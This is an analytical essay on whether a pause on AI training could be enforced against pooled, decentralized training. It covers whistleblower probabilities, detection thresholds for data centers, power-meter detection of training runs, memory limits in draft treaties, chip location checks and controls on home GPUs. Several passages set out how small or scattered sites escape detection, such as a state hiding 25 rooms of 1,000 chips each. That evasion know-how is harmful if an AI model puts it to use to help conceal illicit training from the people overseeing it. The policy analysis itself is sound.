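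Finding a network's organizers may not be enough to stop the training if the network can run without them. Kryś and colleagues describe a possible pool in which the machines coordinate directly and no central organization can switch the training off. They found in 2025 that no training network had fully achieved this.

A single owner does not need to recruit the public, but someone has to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six ways to check whether states are obeying an AI agreement. One relies on security features inside chips and two on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

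The paper concentrates on projects using thousands of AI chips, but a footnote considers training on thousands of consumer devices. Baker and colleagues think this would undermine the three methods based on chips. The methods based on people could still work, because such a large network would probably involve many accomplices. A simple formula shows why numbers matter. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the project, then:

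chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a training run has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 10 people, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In reality, the probabilities are neither equal nor independent. The run's owner would choose loyal people, and an employee of a state project may fear prison. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear.

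Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that governments would agree to a pause only if many people were worried about AI, and that some of those people would be in a position to report violations. But the people who join an illegal run are likely to be those who worry least. Contractors and neighbors are less likely to share the owner's views. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists local residents as potential whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues point out that even air conditioning technicians may know about a data center.

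Rahman recommends paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its program gives informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Rahman says the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rewards can attract mistaken or malicious tips, so investigators would need other evidence before acting. Baker and colleagues recommend that whistleblowing be narrow in scope and not public. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors if they used them in interviews.

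### Buildings, heat and electricity

A large data center is hard to miss, but a pool can consist entirely of small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that detection was mostly reliable for sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use roughly 10 megawatts, and much less reliable for smaller ones.

The main reason is cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
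|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a group of towers on such a small building is unusual. The smallest site in the table fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have air conditioning similar to its own.

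Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many other buildings the software wrongly flagged.

Electricity records similarly become less useful as the load at each site shrinks. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, even if it turns out to be a crypto mine, but a load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of any of the millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States, such as a business with large refrigerators. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

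Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly because many chips have no publicly traced owner.

The study also excluded consumer GPUs, so the figure doesn't directly apply to homes. But every site in the known pools was probably far too small to find this way. A Covenant-72B peer with the minimum equipment used at most about 14 kilowatts, around one seven-hundredth of 10 megawatts.

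A gaming computer training all day uses about 14 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as driving an electric car 50 miles. Infrared cameras can pick up unusual heat from a building, but police in the US generally need a warrant to scan a home with one. The Supreme Court ruled this in 2001, in a case about lamps for growing cannabis. Satellite images of industrial buildings are much less intrusive.

### Power meters at known sites

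Overseers may also need to check what chips at a registered site are doing, since a pause might leave some of them running for permitted work. Most large training runs alternate between computing, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. The cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this pattern with a meter outside the operator's control.

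In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes when the operator was not trying to hide them. It wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run, which would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining a whole day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data center. Other repetitive work could trigger a false detection, including processing a large batch of requests with a finished AI model. The method is also poorly suited to homes. The pattern comes mainly from many chips communicating at the same time, so it is weakest on a single card. The method also needs at least two meter readings a second, while home smart meters typically record electricity use every 15 minutes to an hour.

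A power meter is less intrusive than an inspector who reads the software, because it does not reveal the model or its code. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI code might one day be as secret as the location of nuclear weapons. It suggests a compromise in which an inspector reads the code once while recording the chips' power use. Later inspections would only compare power use with that record.

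### Counting memory as well as speed

Small sites are hard to find, so the registry's rules have to make a large run depend on something easier to observe. Rahman's simulations suggest that clusters too small to register could together exceed the compute limits in existing and proposed rules, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 replicas, so its results for larger runs are uncertain.

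MIRI's draft treaty already prohibits spreading a training run over many sites to stay below its limit on cluster size. It treats machines that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, even if they are far apart. This is hard to enforce because an inspector who finds a site below the limit would have to prove that it belongs to a larger network. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI's summary of Rahman's research, announced a change to the draft that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

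The original limit counted only speed, but some older data center chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. A group of them could stay within the limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, and could therefore hold a larger replica. According to Rahman, the new rule would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

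Training a larger model would require splitting each replica among several sites. The alternative is to train a smaller model on so much text that much of the compute is wasted. Rahman estimates that matching the original quality would take about five times as many sites. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, he puts the additional cost at roughly 50%, while the earlier summary says the change "nearly doubles" the cost of frontier-scale runs. Neither figure comes from an experiment. The additional sites may matter more than the money because they involve more purchases and more people who know about the project.

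The limit would not affect most small users. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit. But a server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 gigabytes and would be covered, although it is only about as fast as 11 H100s, so some universities and small companies would have to register one machine. Rahman also writes that only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes, usually 17 or more chips, would have to register, which contradicts the limit he proposes.

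The memory rule does not cover pools of home computers, because gaming cards use a different kind of memory. It also keeps a very low limit on speed. Baker and colleagues try to protect privacy by restricting checks to projects with thousands of AI chips, and a limit of 16 chips would remove that safeguard.

### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates the memory threshold and five other measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

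| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
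| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |

These are his judgments, not measurements, and he works for the organization that wrote the draft treaty. But the differences between the two columns are plausible. Whistleblower programs show the largest drop among the recommended measures because a reward offered by one country may not reach people working on a secret government project in another.

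Chip tracking addresses the problem of small sites because it follows the hardware wherever it goes. A registry would record each chip's owner and every transfer. Location checks could then test whether the records were true. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

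A chip that stops responding may have broken or lost its connection, so this alone doesn't prove a violation. If thousands stopped at once, the authorities would have good reason to investigate. With location checks, the authorities would know roughly where every registered chip was, which is a modest intrusion for a data center but a serious one for a home. The checks also need features that today's chips lack and that manufacturers often cannot add later, so many existing chips would remain outside the system until they wore out.

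Inspections work with existing hardware. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each country up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. If a training run were spread over hundreds of small sites, that many random inspections would cover only a small share of them. Inspectors would need a lead, such as a tip, a suspicious purchase or a missing chip, to decide where to look.

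Finding one site could expose the rest, since its machines may hold evidence of where they sent their updates. But Decoupled DiLoCo and similar methods let training continue after a site disappears. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting a network's suspected sites in a coordinated operation, not one by one.

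## Whether pooled hardware defeats a pause limited to industrial compute

Buterin's soft pause would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99%, so 1 to 10% would keep running even if the pause worked as planned. Pooled hardware defeats such a pause only if it adds a lot to that remainder. A pool's size relative to the largest data centers matters less, because those data centers would be off.

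### What a 99% cut leaves running

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. A 99% cut would leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents running, and a 90% cut about 2 million. By rated speed, the earlier example of a pool with one million RTX 4090 gaming cards comes close to the smaller number. But most of that speed would not turn into useful training:

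| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One million cards at their rated speed | 167,000 |
| Each card runs half the time | 83,000 |
| Dividing the work among 10,000 replicas makes it six times less effective | 14,000 |

The pool would therefore add about 7% to the compute left after a 99% cut, or 0.7% to the compute left after a 90% cut. The 99% cut would become a 93-fold reduction instead of a hundredfold one.

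The figure of 14,000 assumes that home cards and data center chips reach the same share of their rated speed. If the cards reached 30% and the chips 40%, the figure would fall to about 10,000. The sixfold loss is also untested, so the true figure could be well above or below 14,000. The world's stock of AI chips has probably more than doubled since 2025, which makes the pool's share even smaller.

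Matching the 200,000 H100-equivalents would take more than 14 million RTX 4090s, even if the efficiency loss from dividing the work stopped growing. Households probably own 2.5 to 6 million cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and many of those are slower than a 4090.

The count of 20 million leaves out gaming cards. Those with at least 12 gigabytes of memory have a combined rated speed of 2 to 3 million H100s. If "available compute" includes them, switching off every AI chip would still leave 9 to 13% of the total running, and a 99% cut would require restricting home computers too. Most of these cards only run games, so Buterin's percentages make more sense as a target for AI chips alone.

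The remainder is a bigger weakness than the pool. One owner running 200,000 H100s in one place at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than Grok 4's training run and 19 times the pool's effective compute. In the version of Buterin's plan with weekly signatures, every chip that needs a signature would stop at once, so the remainder would presumably consist of older chips and hardware in countries that refused to take part. A large data center in one such country would matter more than a million home computers.

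### Reasons to tolerate the leak

Buterin wants to slow AI at a critical moment, not to ban it. In *d/acc*, he imagines a fast-moving conflict between people and a runaway AI system, which could lose if it had 10 to 100 times less compute. A 93-fold cut would serve that purpose almost as well as a hundredfold one.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) reports that computing policy specialists Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said fears about scattered training were overstated. The article explains that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train frontier models, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI added that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible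 because the internet was too slow and unreliable.

Erdil's reason has since become somewhat weaker. By December 2025, Epoch AI had concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit pools any time soon and that getting enough hardware would be the bigger problem. Transformer's argument that a group of secret sites would need conspicuous fiber connections is also weaker now, because Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model with bandwidth that existing internet connections between data centers can provide.

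The argument about ownership has held up better. The largest pooled run so far used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. But the argument applies only to frontier-scale training, and some proposals would prohibit much smaller runs.

### Reasons to take it seriously

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks any fixed limit on training compute goes out of date. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), he points out that computing gets cheaper, so a limit aimed at the largest companies gradually catches small ones unless officials raise it. But better algorithms let small models do what only large ones could do before, so raising the limit lets more capable models through. Decentralized training adds to the problem because a developer can split a run across enough sites to keep each one below the limit.

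Ball expects the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI would benefit. Large companies are short of power at any one site, universities and start-ups are short of chips, and export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy. But he thinks a training run resembling Folding@home is unlikely. He also considers compute limits adequate as a temporary measure and objects mainly to lasting regulation, so his argument is weaker against a pause of one or two years.

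Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that if enforcement depends on finding large data centers, pools determine the largest model that can escape regulation. The largest so far is Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The hypothetical pool of a million cards would raise the limit to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that the risk from leakage depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's stock. Their draft therefore has to cover even small clusters.

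### Slowing AI or banning a level of training

Koopmanschap and Barten collected limits from four draft agreements: MIRI's, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. MIRI's limit is the strictest. The table shows how long two pools would take to reach each limit, based on Covenant-72B's average speed and the assumptions about the million cards.

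| Draft | Prohibits training above | Covenant-72B's pool | One million home cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 5 months | 11 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | 4.5 years | 5 days |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 450 years | 15 months |

These limits count the operations a run performs, regardless of how good the resulting model is, so a wasteful pool exceeds them as quickly as an efficient one. The pool that adds 7% to Buterin's remainder would exceed MIRI's limit in half a day, and fewer than 5,000 of the cards could do so in 100 days.

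How much such a breach matters depends on what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They set the limit below the level they would expect to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, to leave room for progress. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025, so the first pool to break the rule might produce nothing new.

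A pool could also start from one of those models, as INTELLECT-2 did, so the draft separately prohibits more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that predate the agreement. INTELLECT-2's run used roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP by the earlier estimate, so it would have needed approval but stayed within the limit.

### Two years or several decades

Buterin's pause would end after one or two years, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers still could not make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

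A short pause gives pools little time to grow. Covenant-72B's pool averaged about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If pools grew 20-fold a year, as they did on average from 2020 to 2025, a pool starting at that speed would match the million home cards after about two years, just as the longest version of Buterin's pause ended. Since 2024, however, the compute of the largest run has grown less than threefold a year. If speed grew at that rate, the pool would be only about 2.5% as fast as the million cards after two years.

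Even threefold annual growth would multiply a pool's speed by 59,000 over ten years, taking it past Colossus 2, the largest AI data center of late 2026. Growth that steady is unlikely, but a plan that lasts for decades cannot assume that pools will stay small.

### A crowd or a state

A government that wanted to break an agreement would have little use for home computers. It could instead put 1,000 H100s in each of 25 server rooms. With one replica per room, and the rate of loss behind the sixfold figure, they would do about as much effective training as the million gaming cards:

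25,000 / 1.9 ≈ 13,000 H100-equivalents

The chips would cost about $800 million, which many governments could afford. Each room would be a tenth of the size at which outside detection becomes mostly reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause is probably enforceable only while the training runs it targets need more hardware than that detectable size. The exemption for consumer hardware makes no difference to the 25 rooms. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover all of them. The 2023 American reporting threshold would not have applied to any of them if officials counted each room separately.

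A crowd of home users is hard to assemble without anyone noticing. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of Plan A, reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander writes that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but could not do so secretly. By comparison, Folding@home's million devices were about 0.05% of the world's desktop and laptop computers.

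However, Plan A's estimate depends on an average device, and most phones and laptops are far slower than a good gaming card. Under the assumptions of the million-card example, about 14 million RTX 4090s could match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. That is less than 1% of the number of computers in the world, but several times the number of suitable cards that households seem to own.

### What people would pay for computing during a freeze

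Buterin's soft pause would switch off industrial hardware, but his essay does not propose banning training on the hardware that stays on. A company could therefore openly pay people for the use of their gaming computers, whereas MIRI's draft would make such a pool illegal.

At present, companies have little reason to pay home users, because renting an H100 costs about as much as renting enough gaming cards to match it. A freeze would take most H100s off the market. Owners might respond to steady payments as they did to Ethereum mining, which attracted perhaps 13 to 22 million cards when an RTX 3080 earned about $2.30 a day. Paying a million owners that much for 100 days would cost $230 million, which a large AI company could afford. A computer with an RTX 4090 running 12 hours a day would use about $1.20 of electricity daily, so many owners would make a small profit. The company would still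 have to outbid businesses that wanted the same cards to run existing models.

Export controls provide a partial test of how developers respond to a shortage of chips. They limited which chips the Chinese company DeepSeek could buy, and *d/acc* mentions that it trained DeepSeek-V3 for only about $6 million. DeepSeek responded by using a central cluster more efficiently, not by pooling home computers. Under a soft pause that cluster would also be shut off, so the example is better evidence about the incentive to improve algorithms than about the incentive to pool hardware.

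Ball compares the likely effect of strict controls to that of the War on Drugs, which drove the drug trade out of sight and made it harder to control. The comparison fits a long ban on small training runs better than a pause limited to industrial compute, which would leave pools legal and therefore visible.

### How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

The estimate that Scher and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability, has large effects over time. The million-card pool could do about one-fourteenth of Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. Algorithms improving at that rate would close the gap in:

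log(14) / log(3) ≈ 2.4 years

The pool could then train a model as good as Grok 4 in 100 days with no additional cards. It would gain that ability slightly too late to matter in a two-year pause. After ten years, training a model of the same quality would take only about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold at which MIRI's draft would begin monitoring. Fifty RTX 4090s in a data center could do that much computation in a month.

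Algorithmic progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. They propose restricting AI research partly for this reason. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Buterin's pause has no such restriction. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so cutting it by 99% would probably slow them down, but nobody knows by how much.

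Buterin's rule of thumb was that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The gap may be shorter for running finished models. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on important tests, and models of that size can run on a good laptop.

Training takes longer to reach the home. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 40% of its rated speed performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/240,000 of Grok 4's training run. Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip speed falls by about 30% a year, so the same money buys 1.43 times as much speed each year. Combined with threefold better algorithms, this gives:

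annual improvement = 3 × 1.43 ≈ 4.3

time to close the gap = log(240,000) / log(4.3) ≈ 8.5 years

At these rates, the gap would narrow by a factor of only about 1,400 in five years. Buterin's rule therefore looks too fast for training. Either figure leaves enough time for a two-year pause, but not for one lasting decades.

### Extending controls to home computers

During a soft pause, officials could offset the 14,000 H100-equivalents that the million-card pool would contribute by switching off another 14,000 H100s in registered data centers, cutting 99.07% of AI chips instead of 99%. This would be much easier than supervising tens of millions of gaming computers. It would not work under a ban like MIRI's, because switching off more data centers does not undo a prohibited run somewhere else.

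MIRI's draft does not call for monitoring home computers, and Plan A would not monitor them at first. According to Alexander, governments under Plan A would consider new measures only if production of consumer hardware looks likely to roughly double from its current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. They could then limit the number of chips sold and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Nobody would need a license for a laptop, but laptops might cost more for a while.

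The redesign may be the hardest part. In 2021, Nvidia sold new gaming cards that deliberately slowed down when they detected Ethereum mining. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company had found a way to restore full speed on most of the others. Training is also harder to single out than Ethereum mining, which was one well-known calculation, because graphics cards use the same matrix multiplication to sharpen images in games and run finished AI models. A redesign also wouldn't affect the millions of cards people already own.

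*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* presents a more pessimistic view. Its author, who advised the American government on export controls for AI chips, spent months looking for a mechanism that would block only very risky uses of chips while preserving users' privacy and freedom in nearly all others, and concluded that there was probably none. If so, a control on home computers would either miss a lot of training or interfere with ordinary use. The author still supports some controls on AI chips.

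Controls can also spread beyond their original purpose. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. A government that could switch off home computers to stop AI training could also switch off those of its critics. Alexander replies that people accept much closer monitoring of their bank payments, and that Plan A's rules would apply mainly to chip factories and data centers. These are good arguments for registering industrial chips, but weaker ones for putting controls inside people's own computers.

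Restricting home hardware would also prevent any benefits of pooling. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap models with many owners could keep a few companies from gaining too much economic and political power. They also see an advantage in using private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, because owners could train on it locally and share only model updates, without handing the data to an AI company.

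The existing pools provide little evidence for the first benefit. One company chose Covenant-72B's design and training text, and Pluralis supplied more than half of the computing power used to train its 8-billion-parameter model.

Pools might also affect safety directly. *Position Paper: Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that splitting a model among independently controlled machines would reduce the risks of frontier AI. The main objection is the "no-off problem" in its title, that such a network might have no off switch. Kryś and colleagues explain that running even a published model on a large scale usually takes data center chips, which a government can switch off. A government would most want that ability during a pause.

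Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays far behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve. But a pause would stop the frontier from advancing while pools kept training, so the gap would narrow.
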